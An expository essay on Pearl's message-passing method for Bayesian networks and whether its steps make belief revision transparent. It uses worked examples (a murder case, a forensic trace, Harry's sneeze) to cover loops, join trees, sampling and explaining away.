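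Suppose the other testimony gives the last holder a causal support of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for suspects 1, 2 and 3. The laboratory's report arrives as the message (0.80, 0.60, 0.50). Each number in the message is the probability of this reading if that suspect had left the print, so the three don't have to add up to 1. Multiplying the two lists gives (0.48, 0.18, 0.05), and dividing by the total of 0.71 gives a belief of (0.676, 0.254, 0.070). The report has raised the probability for suspect 1 from 60% to 68%.

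A second, independent laboratory reports (0.30, 0.50, 0.90). The diagnostic support is now the product of the two reports, (0.24, 0.30, 0.45), so the laboratory evidence favours suspect 3. Combining this with the causal support gives (0.516, 0.323, 0.161). Suspect 1 is still the most likely last holder, but only because of the other testimony. A reader can see this by comparing the two kinds of support, but not from the final 52% alone.

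Pearl then follows the first report on to the killer, with new starting figures. The testimony now gives (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) for the killer. For suspect 1, the message from the last holder up to the killer is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75. The messages and supports translate into words as follows:

| Numbers for suspects 1, 2, 3 | Where they occur | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | message from killer to last holder | The testimony makes suspect 1 the killer with a probability of 80%. |
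| (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) | causal support at last holder | Suspect 1 probably held the weapon last too, but this is less certain, since someone else may have picked it up. |
| (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) | message from laboratory to last holder | This reading is somewhat more likely if suspect 1 left the print than if suspect 2 or 3 did. |
| (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) | message from last holder to killer | The reading also points to suspect 1 as the killer, but more weakly, since the killer may not have left the print. |

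Multiplying (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) by the testimony and rescaling gives a probability of 83.9% that suspect 1 is the killer, against 8.5% and 7.6% for the others.

Pearl's rules prevent this 83.9% from being counted as new evidence at the node for the last holder. Counting it would raise the probability that suspect 1 held the weapon last from 74% to 76%, although nobody had learned anything new.

### The same question put to the full table

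The joint distribution gives the same answer. Each entry below is the joint probability that a given suspect is the killer, a given suspect held the weapon last, and the laboratory issued the report it did.

| Killer | Suspect 1 held it last | Suspect 2 held it last | Suspect 3 held it last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect 1 | 0.512 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.600 |
| Suspect 2 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.061 |
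| Suspect 3 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.054 |

The nine entries add up to 0.715, and 0.600 / 0.715 is 83.9%.

With so few entries, the table is easy to read, perhaps easier than the messages. Each entry corresponds to one scenario. The 0.008 in the second row is for the one in which suspect 2 committed the murder, suspect 1 handled the weapon afterwards, and the laboratory reported what it did. Dividing the first total, 0.600, by the 0.80 from the testimony gives 0.75, the first number in the message to the killer. Both methods calculate the same sum, but message passing groups the terms by link.

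The grouping matters once the network grows. A chain of ten variables with three values each has a joint distribution of 59,049 entries, and finding the total for one value of one variable means adding 19,683 of them. Passing evidence from one end of the chain to the other takes nine messages and 81 multiplications, and each message can still be put into plain words, like those above. Pearl's case against the table therefore applies to large tables. In *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* he solves a problem about a faulty circuit both ways, and does the global calculation first because the problem is small enough.

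The circuit's output is on only if all three of its inputs are on. An engineer finds the output off and input 2 on, so input 1, input 3 or both must have failed. Suppose input 1 fails with probability 0.2 and input 3 with probability 0.1 (Pearl leaves these as letters). The message that reaches input 1 is (1, 0.1), which means that the output is certain to be off if input 1 has failed, but has only a 10% chance of being off if input 1 is working, because input 3 must then have failed. An engineer could confirm this message from the wiring diagram alone. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of a fault in input 1 rise from 1/4 to 2.5, and the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

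### The argument for transparency

Pearl gives several reasons for calculating in this way, such as speed and the freedom to update nodes in any order. But he says the main one is that it makes the revision of beliefs "transparent". Together with what he says about human judgment earlier in the 1986 paper, his argument comes to this:

1. People find it easier to judge whether two things depend on each other than to put a number on the dependence.
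2. Each step takes its inputs only from neighbouring variables, which are related in meaning.
3. People find it easy to interpret steps of this kind.
4. Interpreting the steps gives people confidence in the final result.

He adds that a program could produce explanations automatically by tracing the operations along the active links and describing each as causal or diagnostic.

### Judging what depends on what

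Pearl supports the claim about dependence by observing that someone who is reluctant to estimate P(A | B) can usually say at once whether learning B would change their belief in A. He writes that people also judge with "clarity, conviction, and consistency" whether one thing influences another once a third is known.

In the murder network, anyone who already knows who held the weapon last should expect the same laboratory reading whoever the killer was. People often fail to reason this way about chains. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, counts more than a dozen studies in which participants treated variables as dependent when the graph made them independent. Researchers disagree about why. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2018), in *A Rational Distributed Process-level Account of Independence Judgment*, cite others who think the participants reasoned correctly about a different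 graph because they added their own background knowledge. For example, a juror might think one suspect would have been clever enough to smudge the prints after a murder, which would be a reason to add an arrow from the killer to the reading.

These results count more against "consistency" than against Pearl's comparison, since people could be poor at judging independence and worse at estimating numbers. But his argument depends on the judgments being right, not just easy to make. He points out that a network preserves the qualitative judgments behind it however carelessly someone fills in the numbers. If there is no arrow from the killer to the reading, no choice of probabilities can create a direct influence. Careful estimates therefore cannot make up for an arrow that was wrongly left out.

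### Coins and a detector

Each step is local by construction, because the rules for a node use only its own table and its neighbours' messages. But neighbours may not be related in a way that matters to a person, because the order in which the builder adds the variables affects which of them become neighbours.

Pearl's example of the coins and detector can be extended to three fair coins, with the detector going off if any coin lands heads. The builder might start with the detector. Given that it has gone off, the first coin is heads with probability 4/7. The second is heads with probability 2/3 if the first is tails but only 1/2 if the first is heads, so it needs arrows from both the first coin and the detector. The third must be heads if the first two are tails, so it needs arrows from both of them and the detector. Every pair of variables now has an arrow between them, and the local tables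 need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, as many as the joint distribution. If the builder starts with the coins instead, the network needs only three numbers and the rule that any heads sets off the detector.

A person can still read the entries in the second network. "If the detector has gone off and the first coin was tails, the second is heads with probability 2/3" is a perfectly clear sentence. But it describes no influence of one coin on another, and hardly anyone could supply the 2/3 without working it out from the first network. The simple message rules also fail there, because the graph is full of loops. (They do extend to the network that starts with the coins, although the detector has several parents, because only one path joins any two nodes.)

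Pearl replies that people put causes before effects and so arrive at much the same graph. He is tempted to speculate that human communication as we know it would be impossible without this convention. In the later survey *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), he again says that a graph can represent independence correctly for any order of the variables, causal or not, but that the patterns of independence in such graphs are typical of causal systems.

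The murder network shows why causal order is useful even when reversing the arrows adds no new ones. According to a theorem in Pearl's survey, two networks can represent exactly the same distributions if they have the same links and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. No arrows meet in a chain, so a network with both arrows reversed, running from the reading to the last holder to the killer, could give the same answers. But its tables would be different. One entry would be the probability that suspect 1 is the killer if suspect 1 held the weapon last, which is 0.97 given the testimony but would be 0.80 if the three had been equally suspect to begin with. An expert would therefore have to weigh the testimony before supplying that number, whereas the 0.80 in the original table depends only on how often killers are the last to hold their weapons.

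So Pearl's reply works where people agree about causes, for example that a fingerprint does not cause a murder. It is less convincing for depression and poor sleep, each of which may cause the other. One expert might draw the arrow from depression to sleep and another from sleep to depression. The two networks could give identical probabilities and still pass different messages, and each expert would find their own steps natural. The steps get their meaning from the builder's view of the subject, not from the probabilities alone.

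A message can also carry information from far beyond the neighbour that sent it. The message (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) to the killer's node would look the same whether it summed up one fingerprint report or forty. To find out, a person has to look at the messages further down, and can do so only if the program has kept them.

### Reading a likelihood as a belief

Pearl misdescribes one of his messages. He writes that an examiner who reports (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) is "80% sure" that the print belongs to suspect 1, 60% sure that it belongs to suspect 2 and 50% sure that it belongs to suspect 3. Nobody can coherently hold all three beliefs, because only one suspect was the last holder and the figures add up to 190%. In his formula, 0.80 is instead the probability of the reading if suspect 1 left the print. Only the proportions matter, so (0.08, 0.06, 0.05) would lead to exactly the same beliefs. The program's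 result of 68% for suspect 1 would therefore puzzle someone who had been told that the examiner was "80% sure".

The same thing happens when suspect 1 produces a strong alibi. Pearl enters it as the message (0.10, 1, 1), which means that such an alibi is a tenth as likely to turn up if suspect 1 is guilty as if either of the others is. But he describes it as "only 1:10 odds" that suspect 1 could have committed the crime, which, as a statement of belief, would be a probability of about 9%. Combining the alibi with the testimony and the fingerprint report gives a 34% probability that suspect 1 is guilty.

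This is the same confusion between P(abnormal | cancer) and P(cancer | abnormal) as in the chest clinic example, and if Pearl can make this mistake, a juror can too. People may misinterpret these steps even though they find them easy to interpret, as Pearl claims. The downward messages are less of a problem because, unlike the upward ones, they are beliefs based on part of the evidence. A program could express the upward messages as comparisons ("this reading favours suspect 1 over suspect 2 by 8 to 6") and avoid the word "sure".

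### An alibi counted twice

The alibi update also shows that a calculation can be easy to follow and still contain an error. The killer's node should multiply three lists: (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) from the testimony, (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) from the fingerprints and (0.10, 1, 1) from the alibi. The result is 34.3% for suspect 1, 34.9% for suspect 2 and 30.9% for suspect 3. Pearl's paper gives 40.4%, 33.3% and 26.3%. In place of the testimony, Pearl used (0.84, 0.085, 0.076), the belief about the killer after the fingerprint report. This counts the report twice and makes suspect 1 the most likely killer, when suspect 2 should be narrowly ahead. Shortly afterwards, Pearl warns against using an updated belief as a prior because it counts the same evidence twice. The University of Arizona's lecture slides *Bayesian Inference III* work through the same example with the correct update.

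Anyone checking the calculation can find this mistake by asking what evidence the 0.84 already includes. They would have no comparable question to ask about a wrong total from 537 million table entries. Yet the mistake was published in the same paper that argues for transparency. Each of the three lists Pearl multiplied was a sensible statement about the killer, and the error was in combining them. Readable steps make errors easier to find once someone looks for them, but evidently a reader who isn't looking can still miss them.

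The steps can also be correct while the network is wrong. Suppose the second laboratory had copied the first one's report. A network that treats the two as independent would multiply (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) by itself, and the probability that suspect 1 held the weapon last would rise from 68% to 74%. Both messages would be readable and plausible, and a reader could not tell from them that the network is missing a link between the laboratories. Someone who has checked every step can conclude that the result follows from the graph and its tables, but needs separate grounds for trusting the graph and tables themselves.

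### Understanding the steps and understanding the whole

Lipton distinguishes a model whose every part makes sense from one that a person can take in all at once. Even a network as small as this one can have the first property without the second. In the first version of the example, the testimony gave the last holder a causal support of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The figure of 0.10 for suspect 3 is possible only if the testimony has cleared suspect 3 of the murder completely, because the table on the link gives anyone who is *not* the killer exactly a 10% chance of having held the weapon last, and gives the killer a much higher one. A juror might well accept the 10% as a moderate figure without seeing what it implies. The second laboratory's report raised the probability that suspect 3 was the last holder, but no fingerprint report could have raised the probability that suspect 3 was the killer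 above zero.

Pearl presumably chose the figures to illustrate the arithmetic at a single node and did not intend this. A reader who judged the plausibility of each step separately would miss it, because seeing it requires working out what the causal support and the table on the link together imply about the killer.

A chain of messages is sometimes easier to understand as a whole than step by step. The fingerprint report distinguished suspect 1 from suspect 3 by 0.80 to 0.50. One link further on, the contrast was only 0.75 to 0.54, and after five links with the same table it would be 0.66 to 0.61. Someone who knows that evidence weakens with distance in such a chain understands something useful about all its messages without having read them.

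Thirty years later, in the interview *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl described a kind of transparency that demands less of the user. When something goes wrong, the user should be able to examine the system and find the fault, and when it is working well, the system should comment meaningfully on its progress. He also recalled that the main selling points of Bayesian networks had been transparency and the ease of changing one part without rewriting the rest, as when a car maker replaces a fuel pump. Message passing suits these purposes well. A lawyer who wondered why suspect 3's probability of guilt never moved from zero would have to go back only one link to find out. But the lawyer would first have to think of asking about suspect 3, since nothing in the steps prompts the question.

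People may also hold only part of their knowledge in mind at a time. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) suggests that the brain may assemble causal fragments as it needs them. For example, it might combine a fragment about seasons and rain with another about wet pavements to decide whether a running sprinkler could explain why someone slipped during a dry season.

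## Where the steps lose their meaning

Pearl's message rules give exact answers only if no two nodes are joined by more than one path. The murder network was a chain, so it met this condition, but many realistic networks contain loops. Pearl warned in 1986 that if the rules are applied without accounting for a loop, messages may circulate around it indefinitely and never settle on the correct beliefs. *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* demonstrates that messages keep their meaning, but only for networks without loops.

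### One report by two routes

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) discuss friends who pass on a weather forecast. Suppose (with invented figures) that a radio forecast is equally likely to predict a storm or no storm. Alex and Jessie both hear it and repeat it accurately to Danny. Danny tells a neighbour "storm" with probability 0.9 if both friends said so, and 0.1 otherwise. Alex and Jessie always agree, so when Danny says "storm", the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the probability that the forecast predicted a storm is 90%.

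The network has arrows from the forecast to Alex and Jessie, and from each of them to Danny. The message from Danny's node to Alex's averages over what Jessie might have said. If Alex said "storm", Danny's report has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If Alex didn't, it has probability 0.1. The forecast therefore receives support of 5 to 1 through Alex and another 5 to 1 through Jessie, which multiply to 25 to 1, or 96%.

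Pearl's rules exclude from each message whatever arrived over the same link, but here the evidence leaves by one link and returns by another. The forecast's node passes Alex's support on to Jessie, which makes Danny's report look like stronger evidence about Alex, and the cycle repeats. The messages eventually settle at about 8.1 to 1 on each route. Multiplied together, they give odds of 66 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%, even though Danny reported only once.

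A reader may not notice that two pieces of evidence are partly redundant. In one example, Pilditch and colleagues calculate that a friend's report raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. A second friend's report raises it to 82% if the friends relied on separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they relied on the same one. The researchers cite experiments in which lay people failed to appreciate this redundancy.

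### A trace on the victim

Loops can also make evidence look too weak. Keppens, in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (2026), uses a network about a violent crime in which the attacker may have left a trace on the victim:

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect is the attacker | none | 0.01 |
| Suspect had contact with victim | attacker | 0.9 if the attacker, 0.01 if not |
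| Trace passed to victim | attacker, contact | with contact, 0.9 if the attacker and 0.2 if not; 0 without contact |
| Trace found that matches suspect | trace passed | 1 if it passed, 0.02 if not |

With no evidence entered, the messages give a probability of 0.0039 that a trace passed, but the exact value is 0.0101. Double counting cannot be the cause, because there is no evidence to count. The node for the trace receives two messages, a probability of 0.01 that the suspect is the attacker and of 0.0189 that there was contact. It combines them as if they were independent:

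0.0189 × (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.0039

But the attacker is far more likely than anyone else to have had contact. If there was contact, the probability that the suspect is the attacker is 48%, not 1%. Both messages are true and an investigator could check them, but the result is still wrong.

Keppens notes that the error is below 0.01 and says such approximations are often close enough for explanation. That seems generous when the correct value is only 0.0101. The error also matters once someone finds a matching trace. The exact likelihood ratio is 37, which raises the probability that the suspect is the attacker from 1% to 27%. Circulating the messages until they settle gives a ratio of about 19 and a probability of 16%. Users cannot correct for this by always discounting the answer, because a loop can either exaggerate or understate evidence. Keppens includes a correction factor for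 whatever the messages miss, about 2.6 for the trace here, but this factor describes the method's error, not anything that happened to the victim.

### Merging variables

One exact remedy is to merge variables until no loop remains. In the forensic network, "attacker" and "contact" can become a single variable with four values:

- attacker, with contact: 0.0090
- attacker, no contact: 0.0010
- not the attacker, with contact: 0.0099
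- not the attacker, no contact: 0.9801

The probability that a trace passed now correctly comes to 0.0090 × 0.9 + 0.0099 × 0.2 = 0.0101. An investigator could easily judge these four statements, and they include the connection that was missing from the separate messages.

A join tree applies the same idea to any network. The program links parents that share a child, ignores the directions of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of four or more nodes has a link between two nodes that aren't next to each other in the loop. Each group of nodes that are all linked to one another becomes a cluster if no other node could be added to it. The program then arranges the clusters in a tree and passes tables between neighbouring clusters about the variables they share.

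An intermediate result is therefore a statement about a combination of values. If two clusters share one variable, the message between them is much like one of Pearl's. If they share ten yes-or-no variables, the message contains 1,024 numbers, each for a different combination of all ten values, which is what Pearl disliked about the joint distribution. He thought that merging more than three or four variables "masks the natural conceptual structure" of the network. When variables have many possible values, the tables would become unreadable with even fewer variables. MUNIN, a network for interpreting electrical recordings from muscles, had over 1,000 nodes with up to 27 values each, and a cluster of four 27-valued variables has 531,441 entries.

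The clusters also depend partly on the software, because there are usually several ways to add shortcuts to a long loop. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) say that the right clusters are not always easy to identify from the graph, and that the procedures for finding and using them are "invisible to the user".

### Reasoning by cases

Conditioning breaks a loop by assuming a value for one of its variables, working out the consequences, and repeating this for each other value. The variables fixed in this way are called the cut set. In the forensic network, it is enough to fix whether the suspect is the attacker. If he is, a trace passed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If not, the probability is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Weighting these results by the probabilities of the two cases, 0.01 and 0.99, and adding them gives 0.0101 again.

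Each intermediate result shows what would follow from an assumption. This suits a trial particularly well, because the two cases are the prosecution's and the defence's. Pearl says the method is "not foreign to human reasoning", since people often make an assumption, then its opposite, and compare the results. But ten yes-or-no variables in the cut set make 1,024 cases, which is more than anyone would read.

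Reasoning from even two cases can mislead, because evidence changes their weights. After a matching trace is found, the probability that it came from the suspect through contact is 99.5% if the suspect is the attacker and 9.1% if not. The match also raises the probability that the suspect is the attacker from 1% to 27%, so the correct weights are now 27% and 73%, and the overall probability is 34%. Someone who judged both cases correctly but kept the original weights of 1% and 99% would get 10%.

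There is some reason to expect such mistakes. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) models people who draw fewer inferences from hypothetical facts than from observed ones. In one example, two bidders in an auction each have private information about an object's value. A bidder who wins with a low bid should infer that the rival also bid low, and so probably had discouraging information. Bidders often fail to consider this beforehand, when winning is still hypothetical, but experiments find that they do better in ascending auctions, where they can watch the rival's bids. The paper offers a theory that fits such experiments but does not test it anew. If the theory is right, a program helps by working out the cases for the user, but it should also display the current weights.

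### Sampling

When exact methods take too long, a program can estimate probabilities by generating imaginary cases. In the version Pearl describes, the program calculates the probabilities of a node's possible values from the current values of the nodes around it, then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. It does the same for the other nodes, over and over, and counts how often each value occurs.

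A person can follow the calculation at a node. If the suspect is not the attacker and no trace passed, for example, the probability of contact is 0.8%. An investigator could judge that figure, and could also judge whether the whole imaginary case is possible. But the random choice that follows has no reason behind it, and only the tally of cases supports the final answer. A person can judge that tally only by knowing how many cases went into it and how they were generated. If a program generates 1,000 independent cases from the forensic network and keeps those with a matching trace, it will keep about 30, and its estimate of the probability that a trace passed will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

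People may reason in a similar way. Rehder explains errors about independence with a model called the "mutation sampler". In this model, people imagine a few states, starting from a prototype such as the state where all causes and effects are present, and both the starting point and the small number of samples distort their judgments. If so, sampling might feel natural to users without helping them see when the sample is too small.

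### The limit on exact answers

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for all networks would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, including many famous ones in scheduling and logic. His proof turns a list of logical conditions into a network whose final node has a probability above zero only if some scenario satisfies them all. One such scenario is enough to show that the probability is above zero, but showing that it is zero may require ruling out an enormous number of scenarios.

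This limits explanation as well as calculation. A method that could quickly explain every exact answer in a manageable number of simple steps would be a fast method of exact inference. We should therefore not expect a general method for turning any network's answer into a short derivation that a person can check.

The theorem is about the worst case, though, and many useful networks are much easier. Pearl points out that a program can estimate how much computation a join tree or conditioning will need before it starts, and can switch to sampling if that is too much. The same estimate roughly indicates whether the steps will be readable, since it depends on the size of the clusters or the number of cases.

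### Invented variables

Another way to remove loops is to add variables that nobody has observed. If several symptoms depend on one another, adding a hidden common cause may make them independent once its value is fixed, which turns the graph into a tree. The obvious objection is that people won't recognise what a message about an unnamed variable refers to.

Pearl replies that people do this all the time. If we ask several strangers the time and get similar answers, we assume that they all follow a standard time, not that they influenced one another. Physicians likewise invent a name, such as "complication", when some symptoms seem to influence others directly. Pearl concludes that conditional independence is a "mental construct that we actively create", though he concedes that the urge to find causes sometimes reduces precision.

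This is a good argument that invented variables can become meaningful, but his own mathematics shows that they lack meaning at first. When three yes-or-no variables fit the pattern, the data determine everything about the hidden cause except which of its two values is which. Suppose the cause is "on" in 30% of patients, and makes a symptom 90% likely when on and 20% likely when off. A cause that is on in 70% of patients, and makes the symptom 20% likely when on and 90% likely when off, fits the data just as well. The data therefore don't show whether "on" means ill or healthy, let alone which illness it is. We can check standard time against a clock, but a physician who labels the hidden variable "infection" still needs separate evidence that the label is right.

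### Arrows from data

Pearl's argument for readable steps assumed that neighbouring variables are related in meaning. A program that learns its arrows from data can follow every rule of probability and still not meet that assumption, because the arrows may reflect how someone collected the data.

Steps can lose their meaning even when an expert draws the graph, as happened with CHILD, a 20-variable network for diagnosing babies who look blue because of heart or lung disease. The first version had an arrow from the baby's age on arrival at the hospital to the disease, because it seemed natural that different diseases would be common at different ages. After discussion, Spiegelhalter and colleagues reversed the arrow and made age also depend on how sick the baby was, to reflect when distant paediatricians refer their patients. They also removed an arrow to the oxygen level in the upper body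 because the arrow was medically unrealistic and the expert's own probabilities did not support it.

A program that learned the network from hospital records might well have kept the arrow from age to disease. It could predict accurately, but a physician who read "this disease is more likely because the baby is ten days old" would look for a biological reason, even though the real reason was a referral habit. An unfamiliar arrow could also be a discovery. Pearl describes methods that can find evidence of causes in data, but says their conclusions are bound to be less reliable than those of controlled experiments.

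### Long and competing paths

Even with familiar variables and sensible arrows, people may be unable to predict the combined result of the steps. Pilditch and colleagues note that the result of a chain can depend on the order of its links. Suppose one link makes its effect 90% likely if the cause is present and 50% if not, while for another link the figures are 60% and 10%. When the first cause is present, the probability of the final effect is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55% with the stronger-looking link first, and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% with the order reversed. Yet in both orders, the first cause raises the probability of the final effect by 20 percentage points.

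Competing paths are harder still. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, use a fictitious skin condition that may come from a beach or from a sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen makes a beach visit more likely, which raises the probability of the condition by 32 percentage points. The direct path from the sunscreen lowers it by 4, for a net rise of 28. They also built a version with the same arrows and the same net effect in which the direct path matters more, so readers cannot tell from the graph alone which path is stronger.

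Nyberg and colleagues write that even experts cannot predict how evidence travels along a long path or which of several paths is strongest, citing *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch and others, 2025). The claim is plausible, but the paper supports it only indirectly. It argues from calculations and earlier experiments that intuition about dependent evidence is unreliable, and does not test experts on long or competing paths.

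### Explaining an answer without showing the calculation

A natural reply to most of these difficulties is that an explanation need not follow the algorithm. The network and the evidence determine the probability of every node, whether the program computes it with messages, clusters or the full joint distribution. Pearl later described a Bayesian network as a model of the environment rather than of the reasoning process.

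Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain CHILD's conclusions using the nodes between the disease and the findings, rather than the clusters of the join tree. In their example, three findings reported by telephone raise the probability of one heart malformation from 22% to 76%. The intermediate nodes show that blood flow to the lungs is probably low, which accounts for the X-ray, although the lung vessels appear normal. A cardiologist can judge this explanation without knowing what a join tree is. Nyberg and colleagues also ignore the steps of the computation, and measure an arrow's contribution by comparing results with and without it.

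I think this reply succeeds as a defence of Bayesian networks, but it gives up much of Pearl's original claim.

 

That claim was about the process of revising beliefs. If a good explanation can ignore the process, a program that adds up the whole joint distribution can produce the same explanation, and the only remaining objection to it is the amount of computation it needs. Users also lose a way of finding errors, because a list of final probabilities would not show where Pearl's mistake in the murder trial came from.

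The probabilities of single nodes can make a correct answer look wrong. Before any evidence is entered, the forensic network gives a probability of 1% that the suspect is the attacker, 1.9% that there was contact and 1% that a trace passed. An investigator who tries to derive the last figure from the first two will probably treat the two events as independent, get 0.39%, and suspect an error in the program. The investigator can't follow the correct calculation without the probability that the suspect is the attacker *and* had contact, which no single node displays.

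## When one cause makes another less likely

When two causes could each have produced something we have observed, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other, even if neither influences the other. This kind of step puzzles people even in a network without loops. Henrion and Druzdzel built their work on explanation around a small example.

Harry is at a new acquaintance's house when he starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat there may have set off an allergy. He notices small paw marks on the furniture, and then hears a small dog barking in the next room. How likely is it at each point that he is getting a cold?

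### The sneeze network

| Variable | Probability, or what causes it |
|---|---|
| Cold | 0.08 |
| Cat | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 |
| Allergy | a cat causes it with probability 0.8; nothing else does |
| Sneezing | a cold causes it with probability 0.9, and so does an allergy; nothing else does |
| Paw marks | a cat causes them with probability 0.5, and so does a dog; other causes produce them with probability 0.1 |
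| Barking | a dog causes it with probability 0.5; nothing else does |

Sneezing has two parents, so its local table needs a probability for each combination of cold and allergy. Henrion and Druzdzel fill in the table with a rule known as the noisy-OR. Each cause that is present gets its own chance to produce the effect, and the effect fails to appear only if all of them fail:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

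Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the strengths of the causes that are present, and the leak is the probability that something outside the network produces the effect. Someone with both a cold and an allergy sneezes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Paw marks appear with probability 0.1 with no animal, 0.55 with one, and 0.775 with both.

With the noisy-OR rule, an effect with ten possible causes needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024, but the builder has to assume that no cause changes another's chance of producing the effect. Henrion and Druzdzel's program QIQ prints this assumption as "Cold does not affect the tendency of allergy to cause sneezing". Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, call the noisy-OR the most widely used rule for effects with several causes, but note that critics doubt how often real causes behave this way.

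Readers can also easily mistake a strength for a conditional probability. The 0.5 for cats is the chance that a cat itself leaves marks. The probability of finding paw marks in a house with a cat is higher, at 57%, because a dog or something else may have left them.

### From 52% to 27% and back to 45%

Before Harry sneezes, the odds of a cold are 0.08 to 0.92. If he has a cold, he sneezes with probability 0.907 (0.9 for the cold, plus a little for a possible allergy). If he doesn't, only an allergy can make him sneeze, with probability 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. The likelihood ratio is 12.6, so a sneeze raises the probability of a cold from 8% to 52%.

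The paw marks have no direct connection with colds, but they weaken the sneeze as evidence of a cold. If we ignore the sneeze, the paw marks raise the probability of a cat from 10% to 30%, and so the probability of an allergy from 8% to 24%. This makes a sneeze without a cold about three times as likely. The sneeze's likelihood ratio for a cold therefore falls to 4.2, and the probability of a cold is only 27%.

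The barking proves that there is a dog, which could have left the marks. Again leaving the sneeze aside, the probability of a cat falls to 14% and that of an allergy to 11%. The likelihood ratio of the sneeze recovers to 9.3, and the probability of a cold rises to 45%. (Henrion and Druzdzel print 44%, the sum of three rounded figures.) With all the evidence included at each stage, the probabilities are:

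| Evidence | Cold | Allergy | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Sneeze | 52% | 52% | 53% | 10% |
| Sneeze and paw marks | 27% | 80% | 82% | 18% |
| Sneeze, paw marks and barking | 45% | 60% | 62% | 100% |

Explaining away occurs when one cause of an observed effect becomes more likely, making another cause of that effect less likely. It occurs in two places in this network. An allergy explains away the sneeze as evidence for a cold, and a dog explains away the paw marks as evidence for a cat. If a test confirmed the allergy, the probability of a cold would drop to 9%, almost where it started. If the test ruled the allergy out, the cold would be certain, because nothing else in the network causes sneezing.

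One cause makes another less likely only when their shared effect has been observed, or is at least suspected. Before Harry sneezes, finding a cat in the house gives us no reason to change the probability that he has a cold.

### Signs on the arrows

Much of this reasoning needs no numbers. Henrion and Druzdzel describe a method they call qualitative belief propagation, which builds on work by Michael Wellman. An arrow gets a plus if the cause makes its effect more likely regardless of the other causes, and a minus if it makes the effect less likely. Every arrow in the sneeze network has a plus. To tell whether evidence raises or lowers some probability, the program follows the path between them and multiplies the signs, so two minuses make a plus. An arrow has the same sign when followed backwards, from effect to cause.

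Where two arrows meet at the same effect, the program needs a special rule. If there is no evidence about the effect, nothing passes from one cause to the other. If someone has observed the effect C, the sign between its causes A and B depends on a comparison of two products:

P(C | both A and B) × P(C | neither) compared with P(C | only A) × P(C | only B)

The sign is minus if the left side is smaller, plus if it is larger, and zero if the two are equal. Henrion and Druzdzel prove that this comparison determines the direction whenever the causes are initially independent. For sneezing, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For paw marks, the two sides are about 0.08 and 0.30. So both signs are minus, as they are in any noisy-OR where the causes have some strength.

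The full trace from the barking to the cold has four steps:

| Step | Sign | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Barking is evidence for a dog. | + | dog: 18% to 100% |
| A dog helps to explain the paw marks, which weakens the evidence for a cat. | − | cat: 82% to 62% |
| If a cat is less likely, so is an allergy. | + | allergy: 80% to 60% |
| A less likely allergy explains less of the sneeze, so a cold becomes more likely. | − | cold: 27% to 45% |

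The two minuses cancel, so barking makes a cold more likely. Someone who has never seen a probability table could follow this argument and dispute any step.

Once an effect is observed, one cause can also make another more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Suppose the probability of smoke is 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise (the figures are invented). The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.01, so the sign is plus. After seeing smoke, an investigator who finds petrol should think a spark more likely.

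But causes can reinforce each other and still compete. Suppose each of two causes produces an effect with probability 0.4 alone, they produce it with probability 0.9 together, and it never occurs without them. The causes reinforce each other, since 0.9 is more than 0.4 + 0.4. Yet the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.16, so evidence for one cause still counts against the other. A user who reads that the causes "reinforce each other" could easily expect the opposite.

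### Where the signs run out

If Harry hears a miaow and also has a fever, the miaow lowers the probability of a cold and the fever raises it. Separate positive and negative effects have no definite sum, so the program cannot determine whether a cold becomes more or less likely overall. The same problem occurs when one piece of evidence has two opposed effects, as in the sunscreen example of Nyberg and colleagues. Henrion and Druzdzel's method avoids this second case only because it is limited to networks without loops.

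Considering the evidence in a different order sometimes resolves the conflict. After the sneeze, the paw marks lower the probability of a cold and the barking then raises it, so the signs of these changes don't determine the joint effect. If the program processes the barking first, the probability of a cold doesn't change, because there are no paw marks yet for the dog to explain. The paw marks then lower the probability, so the joint effect must be a fall, and the probability does drop from 52% to 45%. A program that always followed the order in which Harry noticed things could not determine whether the probability rose or fell.

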